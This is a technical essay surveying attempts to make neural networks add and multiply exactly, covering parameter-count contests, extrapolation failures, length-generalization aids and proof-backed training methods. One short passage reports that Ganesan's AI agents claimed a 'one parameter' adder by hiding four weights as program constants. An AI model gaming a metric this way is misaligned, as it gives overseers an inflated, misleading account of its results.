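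AdderBoard's counting rules also affect the parameter counts. The board counts tied weights once, however often a network uses them, and leaves out fixed position codes, a convention it takes from the original transformer paper. Ganesan's design relies mainly on the position code for alignment, but its five parameters don't include the code's period of 11 or the one-column shift between the two heads. These choices come from knowing the task, and training would otherwise have to find them.

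Litzenberger counted 95 parameters in the model when including every non-zero value, and 36 when excluding weights that only copy a signal. Small changes to the model and looser counting conventions would reduce the total to 28, 22 or 12. In the comments to the code, *TinyAdder*, Litzenberger admits that a version with 9 parameters stretches the rules. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a similar contest with a stricter count, which includes frozen parameters and most other numbers stored with the model, so a stored position code would usually add to the total.

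Ganesan's agents soon exploited the count as well. In the session after the five-parameter result, they reached "one parameter" in two and a half minutes by turning four weights into constants in the program code. Ganesan's stricter count includes constants that act as weights, so by that count the total was still 5. In October, Ganesan gave the previous hand-set record as 10 by strict counting, along with a disputed 6.

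Even a strict parameter count treats all numbers as equal, regardless of how precise each must be. The ratio of 10 in Litzenberger's model needs about 34 bits of accuracy, while the angle in Ganesan's needs four or five. The gap between the two lists is therefore only the difference between two record counts made under the same rules. Because the record networks also have different architectures, the gap can't show how many of the additional parameters training needed.

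### Training a hand-set design from random weights

A cleaner test would be to randomise the weights of a hand-set network and train it. A Hacker News reader asked whether anyone had tried this with the 36-parameter design. Litzenberger replied that the design needs double precision, so gradient descent would probably not find it. Litzenberger's essay adds that the model's very large output scores would almost certainly make training unstable. Nobody seems to have published the experiment, but the prediction is plausible because training would have to get the ratio between places right to one part in 20 billion, and single precision can't store a number that accurately.

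The closest attempt used a related design without attention. Liu, in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* (2026), first planned a network by hand. Three weights in the proportion 0.01 : 0.1 : 1 would combine each column with the two below it, and five ReLU units would compute the digit and the carry, using roughly ten parameters in all. Liu expected 99.5% accuracy, apparently per digit, because the network would fail only on three carries in a row. In about 3.6% of random ten-digit sums, a carry has to cross two successive columns whose digits add up to 9, so the planned network would miss the contest's threshold.

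Liu then trained a network of the same kind, making it larger because weights of such different sizes are hard to learn and ReLU units can get stuck at zero. Training succeeded with 181 parameters, and the weights in the first block came out roughly in the planned ratio of 1:10:100. In this case training arrived at something close to the hand-set solution, but in a network about 18 times as large.

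Individual ideas have transferred from hand-set to trained networks more easily than whole designs have. In MicroAdder, the queries and keys share one matrix and differ only by a trainable rotation. Zarechnev took this idea from a hand-set model, and it saved 11 parameters.

Ganesan's design looks easier to train than Litzenberger's, since it tolerates errors of a few percent in its angle and its factor of 2. Training it may still be difficult, because cosines rise and fall repeatedly and gradient descent could settle on a wrong angle. Ganesan reports no attempt to train it.

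## Numbers larger than those seen in training

The networks on AdderBoard train on numbers of up to ten digits, and their test uses numbers of the same length, so it doesn't measure how they would do with eleven digits. When a network learns only from questions and answers, good results inside the training range are poor evidence of how it would do on larger numbers, even on tasks much simpler than addition.

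### Copying a number

In 2018, Trask and colleagues trained small networks to output the number they received. The training numbers lay between −5 and 5, and the test numbers between −20 and 20. They trained 100 networks for each activation function, each with three hidden layers of eight units, for 10,000 steps. The average error rose steeply on both sides of the training range. It rose most with sharply curved functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, and less with PReLU, a ReLU with a trainable slope for negative inputs, because the PReLU networks ended up nearly linear.

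With tanh, the output is a weighted sum of eight values between −1 and 1, so it levels off at some limit, and nothing in the training examples pushes that limit up to 20.

Recurrent networks also did poorly outside the training range. On all six operations tested, an LSTM that read its numbers one at a time had 0.0% of an untrained network's error inside the range and between 95.6% and 98.2% outside it.

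### Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

A ReLU network's output has no upper limit, but it has only finitely many corners, so it eventually follows a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that this happens soon after the training data end. Their theorem covers infinitely wide two-layer networks trained by gradient descent in very small steps. As the input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, the slope of the output approaches a constant, and the difference shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range with an R² above 0.99.

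Suppose a network has learned x² between 0 and 10, and its output continues past 10 in a straight line with a slope of 20, the correct slope at 10. For an input of 100, it outputs 100 + 20 × 90 = 1,900 instead of 10,000. More training examples from the same range would not help.

Addition is linear, so a network that extrapolates in straight lines can add numbers larger than those it was trained on. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network learns a linear function everywhere if the examples cover every direction from the origin. For adding two numbers, four examples are enough: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with their sums. Examples with only positive numbers don't meet the condition. In the experiments, errors were much larger when the examples left out some directions.

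The copying experiment need not contradict this theorem, even though copying is linear and the training range from −5 to 5 covers both directions. The theorem assumes infinite width and enough training, whereas Trask and colleagues used eight units per layer and 10,000 steps. If the last straight piece of a network has a slope of 0.9 instead of 1, the error is barely noticeable near 5 but reaches about 1.5 at 20. The ReLU networks therefore seem to have failed because of how they were built and trained, while the tanh networks would have failed at some distance from the training range regardless.

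For nonlinear functions, the activation has to match the task. Xu and colleagues found that two-layer networks with a squaring activation extrapolated quadratic functions correctly. Four-layer networks with the same activation did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. The two-layer network is the trained version of the hand-set multiplier, and it works because someone chose the activation knowing that the task needed squares. Smooth variants of ReLU are less predictable. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a GELU network whose output diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side.

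### The Neural GPU

When numbers are written as digit strings, larger numbers have more digits, but each digit still lies between 0 and 9. A network that applies one correct rule at every position could therefore handle any length. But short examples can't prove that a network has learned such a rule. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) constructed a binary adder with 14 internal states that matches the correct 11-state procedure on every sum of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones.

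The best-known attempt to learn arithmetic on long numbers from questions and answers alone is the original Neural GPU, introduced in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015). It writes the whole input into a grid, with 4 × 24 numbers for each symbol. Two layers then update every cell from its immediate neighbours, repeating once for each symbol in the input. Gates control how much of its old value each cell keeps. All positions and repetitions share the same roughly 30,000 weights, so the network can run on an input of any length. Cellular automata also update cells from their neighbours and can multiply two n-bit numbers in a number of steps proportional to n, so Kaiser and Sutskever knew that a suitable rule could exist.

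They wrote the numbers in binary with the units first and put one operand after the other. They deliberately did not line up the operands in columns, because older methods for learning automata can already handle binary addition in that form. The network therefore had to bring matching bits together as well as add them. It trained on 10,000 examples of each length up to 20 bits. The table shows the share of answers with every bit correct, alongside a recurrent network with a stack for memory and an LSTM with attention:

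| Task | Neural GPU | Stack network | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 20 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition, 25 bits | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Addition, 100 bits | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Addition, 200 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Addition, 2,000 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplication, 20 bits | 100% | not tested | 0% |
| Multiplication, 2,000 bits | 100% | not tested | 0% |

All three networks were perfect on 20-bit sums, so a test at the training length could not have told them apart.

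The Neural GPU's results are the best of 729 runs with different seeds and settings. Many of those runs worked on numbers of 40 or even 200 bits, but usually only a few worked on 2,000 bits. Kaiser and Sutskever also needed several training aids, such as moving on to longer numbers only once the network got most of the shorter ones right. They also started with several sets of weights, often six, and gradually merged them into one. Without this, the network could hardly fit the multiplication examples. Averaging the outputs of five trained networks almost always gave perfect results on binary tasks.

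In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016), Price, Zaremba and Sutskever measured more systematically how much the results depend on the seed, using about 15 seeds on each of 13 tasks. Of the runs with the original 24 values per cell, 41% got more than 99% of the longer test cases right, compared with 53% of the runs with 128 or 256 values.

### Long carries and padded zeros

Long carries are rare in random binary sums too. A column starts a carry with probability ¼, and with probability ½ it only passes on an incoming one. The longest carry in a random 2,000-bit sum therefore crosses only about nine columns, and only about one such sum in 2,100 has a carry that crosses 20. The 20-bit training sums already include carries across nine columns, so the 2,000-bit test hardly increased the length of the carries, even though its numbers were 100 times as long.

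When Price and colleagues tested the networks on sums constructed to have long carries, the networks typically failed if a carry had to cross more than 20 columns. Adding long-carry sums to the training examples didn't solve the problem, because the training numbers had only 20 bits and couldn't produce a longer carry. The networks then usually got carries across 20 columns right, but not carries across 30.

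For decimal addition, Price and colleagues trained 1,121 networks that differed only in their seeds, and recorded the carry length at which each began to fail more than half the time. That length was between seven and nine digits for 94% of the networks. About 5% reached at least 33 digits, 1% reached at least 52, and the best reached 112. By a rough extrapolation, finding a network that could carry across 1,000 digits would take 200 million runs. The hand-set serial adder, which uses 22 numbers, has no limit on carry length.

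Multiplication also failed on unusually regular inputs. One kind of decimal network got more than 99% of random 100-digit products right and answered 2 × 2 correctly. But with 99 zeros in front of each 2, it produced a long string of wrong digits in the middle of the answer. One network failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits padded with zeros like this. Networks trained with different seeds failed on different pairs, so averaging several networks removes these errors, but all of them failed on long carries.

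Decimal multiplication was hard to learn, and Kaiser and Sutskever never got their network to do it. Price and colleagues succeeded by training the same network first in base 2, then in base 4 and finally in base 10. With 128 values per cell, the network learned this way but failed when it went straight from base 2 to base 10. Freivalds and Liepins wrote each decimal digit as four bits and marked where each digit began. After training on five-digit factors, two of their five networks had less than 1% error on 50-digit factors. Both methods relied on a person finding a way to make decimal multiplication easier to learn.

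### Why standard transformers lose their place

The Neural GPU's weights are the same at every position. A standard transformer has to use a position code to determine which digits belong in the same column. Because the plus sign sits between the operands, matching digits are 21 places apart in a sum of two 20-digit numbers and 31 places apart in a sum of two 30-digit numbers. A rule that pairs digits 21 places apart therefore works for the 20-digit sum but fails for the 30-digit one.

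When position codes number the tokens from the beginning, longer sums may also use positions the network never saw in training. The longest sum of two 20-digit numbers takes 63 tokens, including the plus and equals signs, so if the network has seen nothing longer, its embedding for position 64 is untrained. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) suspected that identifying each digit's column is a bigger obstacle than the addition itself. In their early experiments, standard transformers struggled even when trained on millions of examples with the units digit written first.

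Attention to the matching digit also weakens as the input grows, because the attention weights have to add up to 1. Suppose the matching digit's score is 5 higher than every other token's. The digit gets 79% of the attention among 40 tokens, but only 33% among 300. Training only on short inputs doesn't require the network to make the difference in scores larger.

Carries are a separate difficulty. In *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, Peixu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that a few attention heads in the middle layers control carrying, with each head handling carries of a different length. A network like this may have no head for carries longer than those seen in training. Intervening while the language model Mistral-7B was running raised its accuracy on 20-digit sums from 2% to 38%. Further training produced an additional mechanism for complicated cases, but longer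 numbers remained a problem.

### Aids for longer numbers

The simplest aid is to reverse the digits so that the units come first, as in Ganesan's design, but this helps very little on its own. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) lists earlier results, including networks trained on numbers of up to 7, 8 and 10 digits that could handle up to 7, 9 and 11 digits respectively, the last with random spaces added to the text.

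Writing the answer's digits in reverse makes the school method possible, but a network may still learn a different method. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained transformers to add four numbers below 1,000 and tracked the error in each digit. The networks learned the highest digit first and the units last, even when they had to write the units first. They also learned faster with the normal order. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digits in the reversed training answers with random ones, the networks failed to learn any of the lower digits, although the school method works those out first. They argue that this happens because networks first learn the strongest statistical link in the examples, which in this task is between the leading digits.

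Index hints also mark which digits belong together, by putting the same letter before every digit in a column. The sum 576 + 361 = 937 becomes a6b7c5+a1b6c3=a7b3c9, with the units first. According to the same list of earlier results, networks with index hints generalized from 30 digits to 45.

*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) combined hints, reversed digits and two position methods, one of which uses random position numbers so that the network trains on large ones. All ten runs, trained on numbers of up to 40 digits, had training losses close to zero and perfect accuracy within that range. On longer numbers, their accuracy varied from nearly perfect at 100 digits to 0% at 90. Results inside the training range did not show which runs would succeed, so choosing the best one required the correct answers to longer sums.

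McLeish and colleagues moved the hints from the text into the position code. Their Abacus embeddings number the digits within each operand and the answer, so all the units digits share one embedding, all the tens digits share the next, and so on. During training, the numbering starts at a random value between 1 and 100, so a 20-digit number might have the labels 73 to 92. Training therefore covers every label up to about 120, though never more than 21 in a single number. Networks trained on numbers of up to 20 digits could still add 120-digit numbers, six times the training length, but the designers had set that limit in advance by choosing the range of starting values.

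McLeish and colleagues improved the results further with a looped transformer, which applies the same layers several times, much as a person repeats one step for every column. They also fed the original input back in at every layer. Together, these changes raised average accuracy outside the training range from 92.9% to 99.1%. Multiplication was near-perfect only inside the training range of 15 digits.

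*Position Coupling* (2024) uses a similar idea and gives digits with the same place value the same position number. Networks trained on numbers of up to 30 digits were nearly perfect at adding numbers of up to 200 digits. The paper also works out by hand how a transformer could add with these position numbers, and a trained network's attention patterns were very similar to those in the hand-made design. Training came close to the hand-made solution, at least in how it aligned the digits, but people had already supplied that alignment through the position numbers.

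| Aids | Longest training numbers | Test numbers | Whole sums correct | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed digits, index hints and two position methods | 40 digits | 100 digits | over 98%, best of ten runs | the order of the carries, and a letter for each column |
| Reversed digits and Abacus embeddings | 20 digits | up to 100 digits | 92.9% on average | the order of the carries, and a number for each column |
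| The same with looped layers and repeated input | 20 digits | up to 100 digits | 99.1% on average | the above, and the repetition of one step |
| Position coupling | 30 digits | 200 digits | over 95% | which digits share a column |

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Progress with transformers has been slow since then. In their survey of earlier work, Papazov and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that position codes, formatting tricks and written intermediate steps let transformers handle numbers two to seven times as long as those in training, beyond which accuracy falls quickly. The longest decimal sums they mention had 500 digits, in a position-coupling experiment that trained on up to 160 digits.

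Other work from 2026 points to similar limits. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that large gains in length are still hard to achieve reliably, even with carefully tuned position codes. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trains on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tests on at most 60. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), accuracy on addition fell once the numbers were longer than the eight digits used in training, even though the test was made easier by giving the network the correct earlier digits of each answer.

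In the same paper, results still varied widely with the seed. On one modular arithmetic task, with expressions of length 63, one version of the network averaged 67% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points.

Longer training examples may be the most efficient remedy. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) proved bounds for transformers with fixed precision and found that lengthening the examples can be exponentially more efficient than adding more of them. This fits what happened with the Neural GPU, whose 20-bit training examples could not include a 30-bit carry, however many there were.

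The largest gains of 2026 came from networks that learned from more than questions and answers. Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained a cellular automaton with 99 parameters on 16-bit addition. In the reported tests, it added million-bit numbers without error, including sums where one carry crossed the entire number. But the training examples showed the correct result of each step, which Wei computed from the known rule. The program also rounded each cell to a valid symbol after every step.

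*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) lays out multiplication on a grid that holds the product of every bit of one factor with every bit of the other. At each step, these products move diagonally towards the first column, which adds them up and passes on the carries. A network with 321 parameters learned this step from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. It then multiplied every sampled pair correctly at up to 4,096 bits, 683 times the longest training length.

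The grid explains why such a large gain is possible. A value in the first column is replaced by its remainder after division by 2, plus a carry from the neighbouring cell, plus one arriving product. Each of these is at most 1, so the values in a single step never exceed 3, whether the product is short or 4,096 bits long. Wei concludes that multiplication was never as hard for networks as people thought, and that the usual layout of the digits made it look hard. The point about the layout is fair, but the grid already contains all the partial products, and Wei acknowledges that the remaining rules "could be hand-coded".

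Wei trained transformers and other architectures on the same grid. All of them learned the single step perfectly, but even with this much help, their accuracy fell to 0% when they had to repeat it on larger grids. Wei attributes the transformers' failure to attention weights that change with the size of the input.

### How much is left to learn

Each aid specifies by hand part of the procedure that training would otherwise have to find. Index hints, Abacus embeddings and position coupling largely handle alignment, one of the three tasks that Papailiopoulos distinguishes. Reversing the digits puts the columns in the order in which carries travel, and looped layers or a cellular automaton ensure that the same step repeats. If rounding also keeps the carry exact between steps, only the rule for one column remains. This rule is a table with 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries in decimal, one for each pair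 of digits with and without an incoming carry, and eight entries in binary.

Short numbers can cover every entry in the table for adding one column, so a network that has learned the table and applies it reliably will add numbers of any length. A programmer could also write the table by hand. The Neural GPU had to learn how to align the numbers and move the bits as well as the column rule, and only a few of its 729 runs reached 2,000 bits. Step traces provide more guidance by showing the network each action of the procedure. With them, Papazov and colleagues got from sums of at most three digits to sums of 5,000 digits.

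## Training methods that have reached exact algorithms

A network that correctly adds two 5,000-digit numbers could still fail on another sum. Three groups have combined training with a proof that covers every input in a stated domain. All three used training examples that show the steps of a calculation, but the examples differ in how much they reveal about each step.

### Annotated procedure calls

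Reed and de Freitas introduced the neural programmer-interpreter, an LSTM that carries out a task by calling small named procedures, such as one that adds the digits in a column. In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) changed the interpreter's training examples to use recursion, which made it possible to prove that the trained model generalizes.

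For addition, the interpreter works on a scratchpad with four rows, which hold the two operands, the carries and the answer. Each row has a pointer to the current column. At every step, the LSTM receives the four symbols under the pointers and the running procedure's name and arguments. It outputs the next procedure to call and whether the current one has finished. A few basic procedures write a digit or move a pointer. The training traces give the correct output for every step.

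In the original traces, the main procedure adds a column, shifts the pointers to the left and repeats this until no digits remain. The LSTM keeps its internal state throughout, so its behaviour in column 4,000 might depend on anything in the earlier columns. Cai and colleagues changed the traces so that the main procedure calls itself after each column. The interpreter sets the LSTM's state to zero at every call, so each column starts afresh. The carry isn't lost, because it is stored on the scratchpad.

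Both versions trained on 200 traces of sums with at most three digits, then added numbers of up to 5,000 digits without error. But only the recursive version can be proved correct. Each call of its main procedure involves at most two neighbouring columns, so the LSTM can receive only a finite number of input sequences. Cai and colleagues constructed 20,181 sums that together produce all these sequences, ran the trained network on each sum, and compared every step with the correct program.

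One can reconstruct this number by counting cases. Two neighbouring columns have 100 × 100 combinations of digits, with or without an incoming carry, which makes 20,000 cases. The leftmost column adds 100 single-digit sums and 81 cases in which a carry arrives at two non-zero leading digits. The network passed all the checks, so by induction it adds numbers of any length. The list covers only operands with the same number of digits and no leading zeros, but Cai and colleagues note that a longer list could remove both restrictions.

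This guarantee is strong because it covers the trained network itself, including its rounding errors. The network also generalised beyond the cases it was trained on. The 200 training traces had at most three columns each, so they contained at most 400 pairs of neighbouring columns, and at least 98% of the 20,000 two-column cases were new to the network.

In a smaller experiment, the training examples were five one-digit sums. The recursive version could add long numbers made of the same digit pairs, such as 822 + 233, while the original version could not.

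This method requires very detailed supervision. The traces name every procedure, mark where it starts and ends, and already contain the recursion. The check also requires a correct addition program to compare the network with.

### Forty examples for ten-bit addition

Back de Luca and colleagues prove in advance that training will succeed. Their theorem applies to two-layer ReLU networks with an infinitely wide hidden layer, for which a formula gives the average output after gradient descent.

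The network's task is to carry out one step of their hand-designed adder, in which all columns work at the same time. Column i holds two operand bits, pᵢ and qᵢ, and a carry bit cᵢ. It has four instructions:

- If pᵢ is 0 and qᵢ is 1, set pᵢ to 1.
- If pᵢ is 1 and qᵢ is 0, set pᵢ to 1.
- If both are 1, set cᵢ to 1.
- If cᵢ is 1, set qᵢ₊₁ to 1 (in the top column, cᵢ stays at 1 instead).

A bit becomes 0 unless an instruction sets it. The only training examples for ten-bit addition are its 40 instructions, although there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible pairs of operands.

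This works because of how the instructions are encoded. In the simplest version, the input is a list of 40 numbers, one for each instruction. The training example for an instruction has a 1 in that instruction's place and 0 everywhere else. When the adder runs, a fixed encoder finds all the instructions that apply to the current bits and puts the same positive number in each of their places. The network therefore has to respond to several instructions at once, although it saw them only one at a time during training.

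The average output of the trained network is a weighted sum of the training answers. Because no two training examples overlap, there are only two different weights: a positive weight w₁ for the instructions that apply and a weight w₀, which is zero or negative, for the others. An output bit that should be 1 gets

w₁ + m·w₀,

where m is the number of other instructions that would set the same bit. For addition, m is at most 1 and w₁ is always larger than the size of w₀, so the total is positive. A bit that should be 0 gets only multiples of w₀ and is never positive. Rounding positive outputs to 1 and all others to 0 therefore gives the correct next state. (The printed theorem swaps the two signs, but the proof has them this way round.) If ten instructions apply in a ten-bit sum, the formulas give w₁ ≈ 0.191 and w₀ ≈ −0.026, so a bit that should be 1 averages at least 0.165.

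A single network deviates from this average because its weights start at random values. Back de Luca and colleagues therefore average the outputs of many separately trained networks before rounding. For any chosen probability of success, the number of networks needed to get every step of every sum right grows roughly with the square of the number of bits.

The printed instructions seem to have a small gap. None of them sets q₁, so its average is exactly 0, and when several instructions apply, it rounds up or down at random. Keeping q₁ at 0 or raising the rounding threshold slightly would fix this.

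The other limits are more serious. The number of bits is fixed, so longer operands require new training. The theorem assumes infinite width. Back de Luca and colleagues did not train any networks to add, because the ensemble would have needed more computing power than they had. They checked the formula for the average numerically on operands of up to ten bits. They also trained networks with 50,000 hidden units on a simpler task, rearranging bits, and needed fewer networks than the theory allows for.

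The encoder also does much of the computation, since it determines which instructions apply before the network receives its input. A person could do the rest with one linear layer by copying the 40 training answers into its weights. Outputs that should be 1 would then be positive, and all others would be exactly 0. The theorem shows that gradient descent gets a general-purpose network to do the same.

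### Step traces on a grid

Papazov and colleagues give the network less information during training. Their controller moves around an unlimited grid of cells. At each step it reads the symbol in its current cell, writes a symbol there, and moves to a neighbouring cell or stops. The training examples come from an "expert", a hand-designed program that calculates in the same way. A step trace records what the expert read, what it wrote and where it moved, but not its internal state.

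The expert for binary addition has 11 states. For 1 + 1, it moves right to the plus sign and puts a second plus sign below the units digit of the first number, as a marker. It reads the last digit of the second number, erases it, carries it along the lower row to the marker, moves up and adds it. Since 1 + 1 is 10 in binary, it writes 0 and puts the carry in the next cell to the left. It then moves the marker one place to the left for the next digit. No digits remain, so it removes both plus signs and stops, after 26 steps.

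While the expert is taking a digit to the marker, it reads blanks, writes blanks and moves left. The trace looks the same whether the digit is 0 or 1, until the expert reaches the marker and adds the digit. The controller therefore has to learn by itself to remember the digit. The digit travels at most four columns in the training sums, but 5,001 when the second operand has 5,000 digits.

The controller's memory is a list of numbers h, and each symbol x has its own three matrices:

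new memory = A[x]h, scores for writing = B[x]h, scores for moving = C[x]h.

The controller writes the symbol and makes the move with the highest scores. It has no activation functions, and the version for binary addition has 891 parameters. Training adjusts the matrices so that the scores match the expert's next action.

| Task | Training traces | Longest training operands | Longest test operands | Training schedules that succeeded |
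|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

The test at each length used ten random pairs of numbers and every pair of numbers that repeat a single digit, the kind of regular input that had caused trouble for the Neural GPU. Every step had to match the expert's, and adding two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of 1s takes 50,070,010 steps.

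All nine training schedules for binary addition produced models that passed the random test at 5,000 digits, but four of those models failed on repeated digits. The schedules differed in the number of training steps and in how the step size changed, but all used the same training data, so these figures are not success rates over seeds.

The method doesn't depend on this particular controller. Two standard recurrent networks, one simple and one gated, passed the same tests on both binary tasks in the runs that Papazov and colleagues selected. The designer also doesn't need to know how many states the expert has. For binary addition, memories of 8, 11, 14 and 17 numbers all worked, and only a memory of 5 failed.

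The approach also worked for a much more general task, simulating other machines whose rules are written on the grid. A controller with 4,335 parameters learned this from 75 traces of five programs. It then ran five new programs correctly on inputs of up to 500 symbols.

### Extracting a machine and proving it correct

Longer tests can't settle whether such a controller is exact. Papazov and colleagues prove that no general method can calculate a sufficient test length, so they extract a finite-state machine from the trained controller and prove that this machine is correct.

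To do this, they run the controller on many inputs and record its memory at every step. Memories within a distance ε of each other go into the same group, and each group becomes a state of the new machine. If the same symbol leads from one group to two different groups, they merge the two destination groups. If a group would then take two different actions on the same symbol, ε was too large, so they halve it and start again. For binary addition, 100 runs produced 23 groups, and 22 remained after they merged groups with identical behaviour.

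A variant of the controller makes this easier because the entries in each column of its matrices are probabilities. Further training with a penalty sharpens them until one entry in each column is almost 1. Choosing the largest entry in each column then gives a machine, which has 17 states for binary addition. But this variant is harder to train. On decimal arithmetic, its probabilities saturated early, the gradients vanished, and it couldn't fit even small training sets.

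The proof compares the extracted machine with the expert. For the 22-state adder, it divides the expert's work into 27 phases, such as taking a 1 to the marker, and lists the machine states that can occur in each phase. Fifty checks then confirm that for every symbol that can occur, the machine and the expert take the same action and move to matching states. By induction, they agree on every step of every sum, including sums of numbers with different lengths or leading zeros.

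OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra wrote eight such proofs, which cover addition and multiplication in binary and decimal, as well as the simulation of other machines. Papazov and colleagues verified the arguments, and a program checks the finite parts. The extracted machines are therefore exact without further assumptions.

The proofs apply to the networks themselves only under an assumption. With grouped memories, the assumption is that no further run would change the extracted machine. The evidence for this is stronger for binary addition, where the machine reached its final form by the fourth of 100 runs, than for decimal multiplication, where it did so only at run 1,870 of 2,000. A few thousand more runs might well change the multiplication machine again.

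The probability version relies on the memory always staying close to a single state, with one entry near 1 and the others near 0, which sharp matrices do not guarantee. After sharpening, the largest entry in each column of the arithmetic controllers is within about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ of 1. In the worst case, the small remainder leaks into wrong states at every step and never returns. After about 5.8 million steps, half of the memory would be in wrong states, and the scores would no longer guarantee the right action. The longest addition test takes 50 million steps. More sharpening can reduce the leak to the smallest positive numbers the format can store, which makes the safe period far longer but still finite.

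Cai and colleagues' interpreter avoids this problem by resetting its state at every call, but this controller has to carry its memory through the whole calculation. Anyone who needs certainty could run the extracted machine instead of the network.

### Wrong rules that fit every short trace

The training traces do not determine the right algorithm. Papazov and colleagues showed this by changing one part of the expert to build their wrong 14-state adder. The expert stays in a single state while it passes over the first number, however long it is. The wrong adder instead uses four states to count the digits and stops at the fourth. For 1111 + 1, it stops on the last digit of 1111 without computing the sum.

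The two adders produce identical traces for all 196 pairs of binary numbers with at most three digits each, so training on every one of these sums, even to a loss of zero, could not distinguish them. A similar multiplier has 38 states, while the expert has 32. It agrees with the expert on all factors of up to five digits but stops at the sixth digit of the first factor.

Trained controllers usually didn't learn either of these wrong rules. Papazov and colleagues trained probability controllers with two and three times as many states as the expert, more than enough to represent either one. Five of six configurations for addition passed the full test at 5,000 digits, and five of six for multiplication passed it at 1,000. Since the traces fit both the right and the wrong rules, the preference for the right ones must come from the form of the controller, its starting weights and the way gradient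 descent changes them.

Exactness depends on this preference whenever several rules fit the training examples, as is always the case with short examples. The preference varies between networks. The ten transformers trained on sums of up to 40 digits also fitted their examples, but not all of them could handle longer numbers.

The starting weights may be one reason for the preference. In the ordinary controller, the matrices that update the memory start as the identity, so at first the memory stays the same whatever the controller reads. This is the right behaviour for passing over a number of any length, whereas counting digits requires a new state for each one. But the starting weights can't be the whole explanation, because the probability controllers, which could represent the wrong rules, start with only a slight tendency to stay in the same state. The simple recurrent network that learned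 addition also passed, despite starting from a random matrix.

A preference for fewer states doesn't explain it either. The machines extracted from the successful adders have 17 and 22 states, more than the wrong adder's 14. Papazov and colleagues don't claim that gradient descent always finds the simplest rule, or that the failed runs had learned the wrong rules the researchers constructed. The evidence shows only that training often avoided two particular mistakes.

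### How much of the algorithm the examples contain

All three methods start from an algorithm that a person has already worked out. They differ in how much of it the examples hide:

| Method | What the examples show | What training has to find | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | each procedure call, by name | when to make each call, and the digits to write | the network itself, for any length |
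| Back de Luca and colleagues | each instruction, with its own input | how to follow several instructions at once | large ensembles of infinitely wide networks, with high probability, for a fixed number of bits |
| Papazov and colleagues | the symbols read and written, and the moves | what to remember between steps | the extracted machine, for any length |

Step traces leave out the most, but they still contain a large part of the method. The expert's marker aligns the digits, and its moves show the order of the work and where each carry goes. The expert is also a small program, with ten working states and four symbols, so there are at most 40 situations to learn. Each needs a symbol to write, a move and a next state. The traces show the symbol and the move directly and omit only the states.

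Papazov and colleagues justify the use of step traces with a theorem that Gold proved in 1967. No method can identify every computable function from inputs and outputs alone, but step traces make this possible in principle. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't rule out learning one particular function, such as addition, from ordinary sums. Even when an expert supplies step traces, no method can learn every such expert from a reasonably small set of examples.

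Training was not necessary for these tasks. Papazov and colleagues prove that any expert's table can be written directly into the controller's weights, with a 1 for each transition and action and 0 everywhere else. The hand-set adder would have the same 891 parameters as the trained one and would be exact from the start, even in a very low-precision number format.

Training from traces would be more useful when someone can demonstrate a procedure but cannot write down its rules, as is often the case with practical skills. The results suggest that a network could then recover the missing states, at least for small procedures. But the experiments did not test this, because every trace came from a program whose full table Papazov and colleagues had designed.

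## What training does to weights that are already correct

Training an adder with hand-set weights, for example as part of a larger network, might make it inexact. Gradient descent leaves correct weights unchanged only if they are at a minimum of the loss, and with several common losses they are not.

### A sum with a weight penalty

In a network with output w₁a + w₂b, noise-free sums and the squared error alone leave the weights at [1, 1], but weight decay moves them. A short calculation shows how far. Weight decay usually adds a penalty of λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss. If the operands are independent with mean 0 and variance c, the average loss is

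c(1 − w₁)² + c(1 − w₂)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²).

Setting the slope for either weight to zero gives −2c(1 − w) + 2λw = 0, and therefore

w = c / (c + λ).

With c = 1 and λ = 0.01, both weights end at 100/101, or about 0.990. Every sum is about 1% too small, so 100 + 100 comes out as 198.02. This is the only minimum, so training ends there even if it starts at [1, 1], and more examples don't help. Operands 100 times as large would raise c to 10,000 and reduce the shortfall to one part in a million, but a sum of a million would still be off by about 1.

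A penalty on the absolute values of the weights has a similar effect, giving w = 1 − λ/(2c), or 0.995 in this example. The penalty in Madsen and Johansen's addition unit does not have this effect because it is zero at −1, 0 and 1. They could choose it because they knew which weights they wanted.

### When a counter is exact

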